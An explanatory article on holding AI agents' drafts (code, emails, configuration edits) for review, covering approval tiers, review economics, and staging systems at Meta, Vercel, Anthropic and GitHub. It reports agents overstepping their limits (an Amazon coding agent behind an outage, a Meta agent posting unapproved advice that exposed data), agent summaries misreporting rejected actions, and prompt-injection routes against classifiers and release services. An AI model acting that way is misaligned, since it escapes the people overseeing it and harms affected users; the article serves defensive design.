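# Staging and human review of AI agent outputs before they take effect

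## What it means to hold an agent's work for review

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a code repository, a mailbox or a database. Some organisations let the agent merge code, send emails or change settings on its own. Others stage its work, which means holding it as a draft until a person or an automated check lets it take effect. Staging matters more now that agents write code and messages faster than anyone can read them. Its main ideas are older than agents and come from banking, software development and IT operations.

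### The basic terms

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent, and two publications from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, differ. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or calling other programs. *Trustworthy agents in practice* is stricter and requires the model to decide for itself how to reach the goal instead of following a fixed script. The broader definition is safer for someone setting up a review, because a scripted program that uses a language model in one step can still send a customer the wrong email.

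A draft is a change or message that an agent has produced but that has not yet taken effect. It takes effect when it changes a live system or reaches someone outside the review. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a prototype system for staging agents' actions, makes nearly the same distinction. An action "commits" when it becomes durable or externally visible and the system can no longer roll it back automatically. A file edit commits when the system copies it into the real workspace, and a message commits when the system dispatches it. Before that, the agent can write, rewrite and discard drafts freely.

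Staging means holding a draft where it cannot take effect until someone releases it. Releasing an approved draft means putting it into effect by merging, sending or applying it. The agent must not have permission to change the live system itself, because it could then ignore an instruction to wait for approval. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) states the principle as "Proposals are not effects." The agent may propose anything, even from an outdated view of the system, but only a separate service can turn the proposal into an effect. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes the same division for agents that work on code repositories. While the agent runs, it can read the repository but can only stage its updates, and other software filters those updates after the agent has exited.

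A disputed incident at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 shows what can happen when an agent's work takes effect without required review. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relays a Financial Times report, Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage while it had an operator's permissions and no mandatory peer review. Amazon rejects that account in a public statement. It blames a misconfigured role, which it calls user error, and says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. In both accounts, the access rights were too broad. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems.

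### Three examples

Suppose an online shop uses three agents. One corrects a rounding error in the shop's invoicing code. Another answers a customer who paid twice for the same order. The third edits the firewall, the filter that controls which network traffic can reach the shop's servers.

| Draft | Where it sits | What gives it effect | What undoing it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | A separate branch of the repository, shown as a pull request | Merging it into the main code and running the new version | A revert restores the old code but not the invoices already sent |
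| Email to a customer | A drafts folder or a queue of unsent messages | Sending | Very little: the customer has the message, and a correction is a second email |
| Firewall or cloud configuration edit | A proposed file, or a "candidate" copy of the settings | Applying the new settings | A reversal restores the settings, perhaps after an outage |

A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, shown for discussion and approval before anyone merges it. In some teams, merging starts an automatic deployment, so the code takes effect almost immediately. In others, the code waits for a later release. A pull request can also have an effect even before it is merged, because anyone can read it on a public repository. GitHub warns that an agent under an attacker's influence could use one to publish a secret.

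A fault in a code change can take a long time to appear, so the ability to revert a merge offers less protection than it seems to. Spiker (2026) reported in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* that Microsoft traced its worldwide outage of 12 November 2026 to a software change it had begun rolling out in July. The change ran without trouble for more than three months, until heavier traffic and reduced server capacity exposed a defect. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in a key network gateway stopped responding. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because its laboratories used a different mix of traffic and equipment.

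A sent email is the clearest example of an effect that nobody can undo. Gmail's "undo send" button works by delaying the message for a few seconds, which is a small form of staging. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible, giving the example of an email to a customer. The estimate is based on nearly a million tool calls, which Claude classified individually. Counting individual actions understates the risk for a whole job. If an agent looks up twenty records and then sends one email, the job is irreversible even though 95% of its actions were harmless.

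Configuration edits fall between the two. Much network equipment supports a candidate configuration, a copy of the settings that an operator can edit without changing the live ones. A "commit" command then applies the copy. *NETCONF Private Candidates* (2024), from the internet standards body IETF, describes a problem that arises when programs share one candidate. If one program edits it and a second program then commits its own edit, both edits go live, even if the second program had not detected the first edit.

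A bad setting can do harm even when it is reversed quickly. On 5 December 2025 engineers at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, switched off an internal testing tool that they believed had no effect on customers. The change triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. According to Cloudflare (2025), the change went out at 08:47 and reached the whole network within a minute. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50, and the reversal restored service at 09:12. The failure lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

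Cloudflare released software gradually, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, with an automatic reversal if something looked wrong. Configuration changes skipped those safeguards, as Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains. The company announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that it had finished making such changes safer. The shop can always change its firewall settings back, but that won't recover the orders lost in the meantime.

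### Staged drafts and permission prompts

Most people who have used a coding agent have seen a different kind of check, the permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was built to ask its user before running a command or modifying a file. The agent stops mid-task, shows one step and waits. The user has to judge that step without seeing what will follow, often while busy with something else.

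A reviewer receives a staged draft after the agent has finished the work. Only the release has to wait for the review, so the reviewer can read the draft the next morning, edit it, or pass it to a colleague who knows the relevant code better. Cloudflare's developer guide, *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, describes very different waiting times: a tool's request for input during a task typically gets an answer within minutes, while a stored workflow can wait months or years for approval without keeping the agent running. The guide also describes a hybrid, in which the system saves a single pending action so the approver can return to it later. This removes the time pressure, but the approver still sees only one step instead of the finished work.

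Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best evidence that people treat permission prompts differently from work held for review. It reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task, which they can edit before any work starts. The comparison is suggestive at most. Most prompts concern routine commands that should be approved, people may reject a plan as a matter of taste, and a plan describes intended work rather than finished work.

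An experiment in the same publication gives more direct evidence about attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have lowered the overall rate but does not readily explain the decline within a session.

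Anthropic has since replaced most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Human review then tends to move to the end of the job. At the robotics company Nuro, for example, agents work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. Prompts are still useful for actions that can't be drafted first, such as a command that must run on a live machine, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

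### Why the order of a task matters

Another weakness of approving steps one at a time is that acceptable steps can combine to cause harm, a problem that more attentive users would not solve. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates an outage. It reads the system's logs, which happen to contain an API key (a password that programs use), summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message to the engineers' chat channel. Reading logs is necessary and telling the team is expected, but together these steps send material from a file containing a secret to everyone in the channel.

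The researchers built 45 workflows with risks of this kind. An agent without protection carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences, most of which look at a single instruction, command or output, stopped 14 in time. Cordon held back the effects, examined the whole chain and stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows to contain such risks, so the result is little evidence of how often they occur in ordinary work.

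Actions that are each correct can still cause harm if they happen in the wrong order. Suppose the shop's agent replaces a firewall rule by deleting the old one and then adding the new one. Customers cannot reach the shop between the two steps. Adding the new rule before deleting the old one may avoid the interruption.

Human engineers made a far more serious mistake of this type at the Australian telephone company Optus on 18 September 2025. Its contractor Nokia was upgrading eighteen firewalls. As a precaution, an engineer isolated the sixteenth before starting work on it, but nobody had first diverted its traffic. Ordinary calls still went through by another route, but many emergency calls did not. According to *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade* (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025), the failure lasted almost 14 hours and blocked about 75% of the emergency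 calls from 605 people, two of which ended in deaths.

Three Nokia engineers had reviewed the procedure beforehand without noticing the missing step. An independent inquiry commissioned by Optus's board put this down to carelessness and a failure to follow process. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the inquiry, objects that the engineers carried out exactly the procedure that their colleagues had selected and reviewed. That objection is more useful to anyone designing a review, because a person who checks each listed step won't notice a step missing from the list.

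A reviewer who looks only at the end result can also miss damage the agent did along the way. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for coding agents, uses the term "harmful success" for cases in which an agent completes an innocent task but also does damage, for example by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. An agent correcting invoices might get the totals right but also open a private folder to every user. A useful draft therefore lists everything the agent proposes to change, in the order the changes will take effect.

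### Where the practice comes from

Banks have long required two people for acts that one person could abuse. For example, two employees each hold part of the combination to a vault, or one clerk enters a large payment and another releases it. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that commercial computer systems should enforce the same separation of duties, so that nobody could be the only one to approve a change they had produced. Chen and colleagues consider this work one of the forerunners of their own.

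The pull request comes from open-source projects, where strangers who have no right to alter the main code ask a maintainer to "pull" in their changes. GitHub built that request into its website in 2008, and companies later adopted it for colleagues who already trust each other. IT departments developed change control, in which a change to a running system needs a written request, a risk assessment, an authorisation and a plan for reversing it. The British government's ITIL guidance spread the practice from the late 1980s. Change control depends heavily on the risk assessment being right. Optus's fatal upgrade, for example, went ahead with a risk rating of "no impact".

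All of these arrangements assumed that a person had made the change and could explain it. When an agent makes the change, the person who asked for the work (the requester) may never have read the result.

### Four questions for the process

An organisation that wants to stage its agents' work must answer four questions, all of which arise with the email to the customer who paid twice. One is where drafts are stored, because a drafts folder is no safeguard if the agent can also send what is in it. Another is who approves them. A reviewer is any person or AI system that examines a draft and comments on it, and an approver is a reviewer whose consent counts towards release. The organisation has to decide whether the requester can also be the approver.

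An organization that holds an agent's drafts for review has to decide who may read the data in them. If a drafted email quotes a customer's orders and payments, a colleague with no access to the payment database could read them in the review queue. The organization also has to work out which legal duties apply. The stored draft is a new copy of personal data (information relating to an identifiable living person), and data protection law can cover that copy even if nobody ever sends the email.

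## Deciding which drafts need a person's approval

Not every draft needs a person's approval. The online shop's agents might produce hundreds of drafts a day, from a corrected typo to a new firewall rule. Staff who had to approve all of them would spend most of their time on drafts that could do little harm. The shop therefore needs a way to sort drafts before anyone reads them.

### Three tiers

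Amazon's cloud division sorts agents' actions by impact and reversibility. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* names three tiers:

- Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and go ahead without a person.
- Notify actions carry medium risk. They also go ahead, but an operator hears about them.
- Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and wait for a person's explicit consent.

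It helps to split a draft's impact into reach and sensitivity. Reach is the number of people or systems the draft would affect. Sensitivity depends on what it touches, such as money, access rights or personal data. A typo on an online shop's home page has wide reach but little sensitivity, and it is quick to fix. A one-line change to the shop's login code may be just as small, but it could let strangers into every customer's account.

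The notify tier only works if the operator can still act on the notice. Once an email has gone out, the operator can only try to repair the damage. A short delay before release solves this by giving the operator time to stop the draft.

AWS recommends enforcing the tiers with a policy outside the agent and filtering out obvious violations before a person sees them. It also recommends a time limit on each approval, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. For most drafts the safe default is to leave them unreleased. But holding back a firewall rule meant to stop an attack in progress isn't safe, so the shop needs a second reviewer on call for urgent drafts.

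### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows where to draw the line between the tiers. Human review pays when

(chance of a harmful draft) × (chance the reviewer catches it) × (cost of the harm) > cost of the review.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows a version of this rule in which an agent should pass a decision to a person when its chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. This version assumes that the person always decides correctly. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) also accounts for the reviewer's errors, which is why the rule above includes the chance of catching the problem.

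As a made-up example, suppose 0.4% of the shop's code drafts are harmful, a reviewer catches half of those, and each harmful draft that gets through costs $10,000. A review then prevents $20 of harm on average. If it takes twenty minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour, it costs $30, so the shop loses $10 on every review. For drafts that could do $100,000 of harm, such as changes to the payment system, the same review prevents $200 of harm on average, so it is clearly worthwhile. Review breaks even when a harmful draft would cost $15,000.

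The chance of harm matters as much as its cost, and it varies a lot between organisations. According to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), about 5% of code changes at Amazon's streaming service led to an incident serious enough for a formal report. At that rate, reviewing even the $10,000 draft would prevent an average of $250 of harm.

The time a review takes is also easy to underestimate. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a Google figure that the author of an average change does about 60 minutes of active work between sending it for review and submitting it, not counting the reviewer's time. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds that every minute spent on one draft delays the others in the queue.

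Reviewers may also become less reliable as the queue grows, as the model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) assumes. If adding hundreds of minor drafts lowers the shop's catch rate from 50% to 40%, each $100,000 draft loses $40 worth of protection. This loss adds to the cost of reviewing the minor drafts, which already exceeds what those reviews save.

If the number of reviews is fixed, the best policy is to rank drafts by expected saving (harm prevented minus review cost) and review them from the top down. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves this and shows that each additional review saves no more than the one before. Reviewers should stop when the next draft's expected saving reaches zero, even if they have time left.

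Some drafts that would not need review if judged individually can still be worth reviewing, because errors can spread when agents build on each other's unreviewed work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by assuming that each unreviewed action does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions rises. In its example, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions when the basic harm per action is about a third of the review cost, and 92% of actions when that harm is 80% of the review cost. These percentages depend on an assumed rate of spread, but they support checking a sample of low-risk drafts instead of none.

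### Estimating the chance of harm

Agents may not reliably judge which of their own drafts need a person's approval. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions taken from real records, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and had each model either act on its answer or pass it to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

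The models also differed widely in caution. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano held back until about 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted caution in the study, so newer models, including the much stronger ones OpenAI has since released, need their own tests. The researchers then trained one model to calculate expected losses. It chose correctly almost every time when they told it how accurate its answer was likely to be, and about 84% of the time when they didn't, so the estimate of risk has to come from outside the agent.

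One way to decide which drafts need approval is to use a statistical model trained on past changes. Kurup and colleagues built one from 2,980 changes at Prime Video, 149 of which had caused incidents. Their best model found 79% of the harmful changes, and 93% of the changes it flagged were harmful. At those rates, it would send about 127 changes to a person and miss about 32 harmful ones. A language model that judged the changes directly found nearly the same share of harmful changes, but it would have flagged about 740 changes, most of them harmless.

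Code complexity was a strong predictor, while the number of added and deleted lines was a weak one. A limit on the number of changed lines is easy to enforce, but it won't catch a short change to complicated code. These results come from tests on past changes, and the predictions could be less accurate in live use.

### Meta's RADAR

The largest published example of this kind of sorting is RADAR, the system Meta uses to decide which code changes can go live without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Meta built RADAR because code changes were increasing faster than reviewers could handle them. In one year, changes per developer rose 51%, with agents responsible for more than 80% of the increase, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

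RADAR first separates changes written by people from changes written by programs. If the program is a script that makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, such as renaming a function, engineers approve the script once, and its changes then skip the individual risk score and AI review. A language model can produce something different each time, so each of its changes goes through every later stage.

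In the next stage, eligibility, RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley law on financial reporting, and code that already requires extra reviews. Meta's coding agent works from prepared task instructions called runbooks. To be eligible, a runbook must, over the previous 60 days, have landed (merged) a minimum number of changes, caused no production incidents, and had few reverts (merged changes that were undone) or rejections by people. Daily caps limit how much one runbook can land, and Meta permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas. Human authors must meet requirements on role and on-call duty, and RADAR blocks any of their changes that contain certain files or phrases.

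Each remaining change gets a Diff Risk Score, a prediction of how likely it is to cause a production incident. ("Diff" is Meta's word for a proposed code change.) The thresholds are percentiles, so at P20 only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores pass.

| Source of the change | Default threshold |
|---|---|
| Runbook with a strong safety record | P50 |
| Other AI sources | P20 |
| Human author | P5 |

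Trusted runbooks get more freedom than people, presumably because each repeats a narrow task and has a track record to check. Groups within Meta can set their own thresholds, and one has set its threshold for automated changes so loosely that it effectively relies on the next stage alone.

In that stage a language model reads the code and looks for safe types of change, such as removing unused code, and for warning signs, such as a security flaw. It accepts a change only if every part falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single warning sign sends the change to a person. Deterministic checks, such as automated tests, must also give an acceptable result.

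In the last stage, an approved automated change lands after a delay during which a person can still reject it. A human author whose change passes can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. Changes that meet stricter criteria need no human review.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed by RADAR had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. RADAR's changes were chosen for their low risk, so these rates should be lower even if its reviews added nothing.

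*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the Diff Risk Score, suggests how much the selection alone could explain. It found that the half of changes scored as riskiest contained 84.6% of those that caused severe incidents. A change in the safer half was therefore about 5.5 times less likely to cause one, before any exclusions or AI review. The safer half still contained about 15% of the changes that caused severe incidents, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a change is safe.

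The published revert and incident rates are also per change reviewed, but 38% of those changes did not land through RADAR. If only changes that landed through RADAR could be reverted or cause incidents, the revert rate would be about 54% of the comparison rate instead of a third, and the incident rate about a thirty-first instead of a fiftieth. The true correction depends on how many of the other changes people later approved.

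Meta had experts examine the incidents, and the paper's footnote seems to mean that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is better evidence for RADAR than the raw rates, although it depends on Meta's own judgement in hindsight. Sending a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers would have been a fairer test, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random.

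They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. If they mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the reduction is about 77%. If they mean 3.3 times as long, it is about 70%. Their other figure, a 35% cut in the time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review, doesn't have this problem.

Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50 and reports no decline in safety. But it gives only combined incident and revert rates for the whole rollout, so readers can't compare the periods before and after the change.

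### Vercel's experiment

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, ran a smaller experiment with a better comparison group. Its largest code repository receives more than 400 pull requests a week, all of which used to need human approval. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that people had approved over half of them without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Vercel's conclusion that mandatory review was "already theater" goes too far, because a reviewer who reads a sound change carefully may also have nothing to say.

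Vercel's classifier is a language model that reads a pull request's title, description and changed code, quotes its evidence and labels the request high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as high risk. Changes to styling, documentation, tests and switched-off features count as low risk. Two fixed rules override the model by requiring a person's review for any pull request that changes 100 or more files and for any change to code with designated owners. A person also reviews the change if the model fails or gives an invalid answer.

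The classifier costs about five cents per assessment. It labelled 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk, and the rest as low risk. Fixed keyword or path rules are still useful because they could catch some of the changes labelled low.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, labels appeared only as an informational check while the team spent about three weeks improving the classifier's instructions. In the second, the labels appeared as comments, with reasons, and engineers could report mistakes. In the third, the system approved low-risk pull requests itself, though engineers could still ask for a review.

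Before starting, the team decided it would end the experiment if the revert rate exceeded 5.1% (three times the normal 1.7%), rollbacks of the live site exceeded 7.2 a week, or engineers turned against it. The rollback limit was also supposed to be three times the normal rate, which implies a normal rate of 2.4 a week, but Vercel later gives the earlier rate as 2.8.

The revert limit was also too loose to protect against the risk Vercel was taking. Engineers normally reverted about 0.4% of low-risk changes, and that rate could have risen tenfold among the unreviewed ones without pushing the repository's overall revert rate past 5.1%. A separate limit for unreviewed changes is much more sensitive, and Vercel compared that group against a 1% safety threshold when it reported its results.

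Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two (0.39%) of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. Vercel gives 0.6% as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the unreviewed group, which matches the 0.57% calculated by the Wilson method. The interval for the reviewed group overlaps with this, running from 0.11% to 1.41%. Even if both groups carried the same risk, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time by chance. The experiment suggests that skipping review did no large harm here, but it can't show that unreviewed changes were safer.

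The engineers chose which changes to have reviewed. They may have picked the ones they doubted, which would make the reviewed group riskier from the start. Reverts also measure only harm that someone noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change, so they can miss a slow page or a duplicated function that stays in the code for years.

One change during the experiment caused an incident and was rolled back. It altered how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had correctly labelled it high risk, but the review failed, and a person approved and merged it.

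Average merge time fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Engineers also began merging more in the evenings and at weekends, when fewer colleagues are around to notice a fault. Meta, by contrast, used its early risk score to hold back the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends for that reason. A company that drops human review may therefore want stricter limits outside working hours.

### Anthropic's tiers and samples

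Agents write about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company sorts whole areas of its code by risk and decides how much to automate in each. Some entire codebases still require strict human approval. This is coarser than scoring every change, but an agent can't move its work into a lower risk tier by describing it as harmless.

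A new AI reviewer at Anthropic starts in a trial period called shadow mode. People must approve its comments until it has earned trust, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past it. Once the reviewer can approve changes itself, the company logs the reasons for each approval, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes.

Weighting the sample matters because serious errors are rare. Suppose again that 0.4% of approved changes are harmful and a person catches half of them. A random sample of 100 would have only an 18% chance of revealing one or more, and the company would need to check about 1,500 to have a 95% chance. Clinton does not give Anthropic's sampling rate or the errors its samples found, so outsiders can't judge how well the sampling works.

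Clinton reports that the current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had got past whatever checks were in place at the time, so the figure is evidence for adding AI review but not for removing human reviewers.

Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* advises customers to vary an agent's freedom by environment as well. The agent can deploy freely in a development environment, where mistakes reach no customers, but a named release manager must authorise anything that goes live. The same change can therefore move from the autonomous tier to the approve tier when it is ready for release.

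### Should a person approve everything?

The main argument against reviewing every draft is that reviewers have limited attention. Bhati argues that if a person must read every line, agents can produce no more finished work than people have time to read. After Vercel stopped requiring review for low-risk changes, the wait for a first review of large, high-risk ones fell from 24.7 hours to 9. The share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. These are before-and-after figures, so other changes may have contributed, but they fit the idea that people review better when they have less to review. However, the share of high-risk changes that people approved with little scrutiny barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

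Intercom, which makes customer service software, has a similar policy. Its *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the company automatically approves over 19% of its pull requests but does not do so for large ones. It also reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written server code and 5.39% of human-written server code. Those rates don't measure the effect of skipping human review, because they compare code by who wrote it, not who approved it. Authorship may not explain the gap either. Greptile's *Rise of the overnight agents* compared AI-written and human-written changes by the same developers and found revert rates of about two to four per thousand for both. Greptile sells AI code review, so it had no obvious reason to play down an advantage for AI.

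The coding platform Ona is more cautious. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes six conditions for automatic approval. A change must have fewer than 1,000 changed lines and must not touch database migrations, infrastructure settings, login and permission logic, audit logs, or the formats programs use to exchange data. Engineers can't classify their own changes, and a person still clicks the merge button. Stark reports large gains in speed but no revert or incident rates, so it is unclear whether the policy lets more faulty changes through.

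The first argument for reviewing every draft is that these measurements miss some kinds of harm. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' code added more redundancy and technical debt per change than human code. Technical debt is the extra work that poor design creates later. Engineers rarely revert a change for these problems, so a company could have a low revert rate while its code becomes harder to maintain.

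Review also teaches people how their systems work, and an engineer who has never read the invoicing code will struggle to fix it during an outage. Adams and colleagues think RADAR reduces this learning only slightly at present, because it mostly handles changes unlike those people typically review, but they warn that this may change as RADAR expands.

Sorting also gives attackers a new target, because instructions hidden in a code change may cause the classifier to label it low risk. Vercel strips out invisible characters, tests the classifier against such attacks and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors. It says the worst a successful attack could do is get one low-risk change through. But an attacker would want to get a dangerous change labeled low risk, so the fixed rules that no label can override are what actually limit the damage.

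On balance, universal review makes sense where nearly every draft could do serious harm, or where there are few enough drafts to read carefully. A bank's payment system may meet both conditions. For a large volume of reversible, well-tested changes, the evidence favours tiers combined with sampling. No company has published a randomised comparison, so the people setting the tiers should include slow harm in their estimates as well as reverts.

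### Emails and configuration edits

All these results concern code. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of agent-written customer emails or configuration edits with and without human review. The shop can still use the break-even rule, but it has to base the numbers on weaker evidence.

Under AWS's definition, every email belongs in the approve tier because it can't be unsent. Some companies are less strict. Salesforce's *AI agents reply to LY Corporation’s service emails, reducing rep burnout* describes how LY Corporation, a Japanese internet company, lets an agent answer the most common enquiries and sends cases that need judgement to staff. Salesforce sells the agent, and its account shows that the practice exists but not how often the replies are wrong.

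The software vendor Robylon reports that people later had to correct 2.9% of the email threads its own agent had closed alone, with a range of 1.8% to 4.6% across customers. The figure leaves out errors nobody noticed, and there is no human-reviewed group to compare it with. If it is roughly right, and a reviewer paid $30 an hour spends two minutes on each email and catches half the errors, each review costs $1. Review is then worthwhile when a bad email would do more than about $69 of harm. A wrong delivery date usually does less, but promising a refund the shop doesn't owe or quoting another customer's orders can easily do more.

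The nearest evidence on people reviewing drafted messages comes from medicine. In live trials of AI-drafted replies to patients, doctors used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. In one trial of 10,679 replies, included in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. A shop that moves sensitive emails to the approve tier should therefore not expect to save much staff time on them.

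Review can still greatly improve a text. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Missing information was harder to spot than wrong information. Answering customers is a different task, so the shop may not catch a similar share of errors.

Messages to colleagues can also do harm. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* describes an agent that posted technical advice on an internal forum without its user's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorized staff for nearly two hours. Meta said that nobody misused the data. The post was easy to delete, but its possible effects included anything a reader might do in response.

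Configuration edits need more caution than their size suggests, as Cloudflare's outage showed. Meta says configuration changes are another large cause of its incidents, after code changes, and that its risk models for them are at an earlier stage than those for code. Vercel and Ona send infrastructure changes to a person, so their favourable results don't cover those changes.

The shop can sometimes lower the risk of an edit instead of adding a review. Suppose a new firewall rule has a 1% chance of causing a $50,000 outage, and a reviewer would catch half of such errors. A $30 review prevents $250 of harm on average. If the shop first applies the rule to one of its twenty servers and reverses it automatically when traffic drops, the possible harm falls to $2,500 and the review prevents only $12.50 on average. This safeguard doesn't work for a rule that lets too much traffic in. Opening the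 customer database to the internet causes no drop in traffic, and reversing the rule won't recover data already copied.

These considerations suggest the following starting tiers for the shop.

| Draft | Can the shop undo it? | Reach and sensitivity | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a help page | Yes | Many readers, little at stake | Autonomous |
| Correct rounding in invoices | The code, but not invoices already sent | Every customer, money | Approve |
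| Tell a customer when a parcel will arrive | No | One person, little at stake | Autonomous, with sampling |
| Answer the customer who paid twice | No | One person, money and payment data | Approve |
| Block one abusive address at the firewall | Yes | Usually one visitor | Notify |
| Open the firewall to a new service | The rule, but not data already copied | Potentially all data | Approve |

The parcel emails are an exception to AWS's rule on irreversible actions, and the shop should justify that exception with its own data. It can start as Vercel did, by labelling emails while staff still approve every one, and count how often staff correct an email labelled low risk. If staff read 300 such emails carefully and find nothing to correct, the true error rate is probably below about 1.3%.

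## Storing drafts so that the agent cannot put them into effect

The process that writes a draft must not have the credentials needed to release it. A credential is anything that proves a program's right to act on a system, such as a password or an access token. If the shop's email agent had the credential for sending, text hidden in an incoming message could cause it to send its own draft.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent writes drafts to a store, and a separate release service carries out the approved ones. Only the release service holds the credential for the live system. It contains no language model, so it cannot follow instructions hidden in a draft.

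The rule also covers credentials that the agent could find. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, the programs in a job share one machine by default. GitHub warns that access tokens are stored there in environment variables and configuration files that every program can read. An agent with a command line could read a token and use it directly, even if nobody gave it a tool for that purpose. GitHub therefore runs its agents in an isolated container and keeps the tokens in other containers, which make authenticated calls on the agents' behalf.

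### GitHub's safe outputs

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run AI agents on code repositories, apply the rule through a mechanism called safe outputs. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes the mechanism in detail. Suppose the shop wants an agent to read its error reports and create issues, which are entries in a repository's list of bugs and tasks.

1. The shop lists the permitted operations in the workflow's configuration, here up to three new issues per run. A compiler generates the necessary jobs and gives each one only the permissions it needs.
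2. The agent runs with a read-only token. To propose an issue, it calls a tool and supplies a title and text.
3. The program behind the tool checks the structure of the request and adds it as one line to a file. It does not create the issue.
4. When the agent has finished, its job uploads the file as an artifact, a stored file that later jobs can download.
5. An automatic scan examines the proposed operations for threats.
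6. A separate job with write permission downloads the file, checks each request again and creates the issues that pass.

The last job checks the type and structure of each request, then the number of requests. It then cleans the text, removes links to websites not on the shop's list, and confirms that the agent may write to the repository it named. The job contacts GitHub's live system only after these steps. If the agent proposes four issues when the limit is three, the job creates none of them. If a request fails one of the other checks, the job drops only that request.

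The agent gets the reply "success" as soon as its request is in the file, before the later job has accepted or rejected it. Its closing summary may therefore describe an issue as created when the job rejected it. The record of the release is a more reliable source for what happened than the agent's summary.

An attacker can also target the release service through the files the agent leaves behind. GitHub describes a process that holds a token and runs Git, the version control program, in folders the agent can write to. The agent could plant a Git configuration file there that names a different repository or contains settings that Git would run as commands. GitHub's defences include using a list of folders fixed in advance and checking that the repository is a permitted one before any write. A release service should likewise treat everything in a draft as data and never run any of it with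 the service's credentials.

Safe outputs limit what a misled agent can do, but they don't guarantee that a person sees the draft. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that some configurations publish content or merge pull requests automatically. The specification lists manual approval among the inadequate traditional defences because it creates bottlenecks. An organization that wants human approval has to add it, for example by letting the agent propose pull requests but requiring a person to approve each merge.

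### Preview mode and the threat scan

GitHub also offers a preview mode called "staged mode". The agent does its full analysis, but the workflow skips every write and shows in the run's summary what it would have written. According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the preview includes every completed field, such as an issue's title, text and labels. The shop can turn the mode on for just one type of output, such as pull requests, and let the agent post comments normally.

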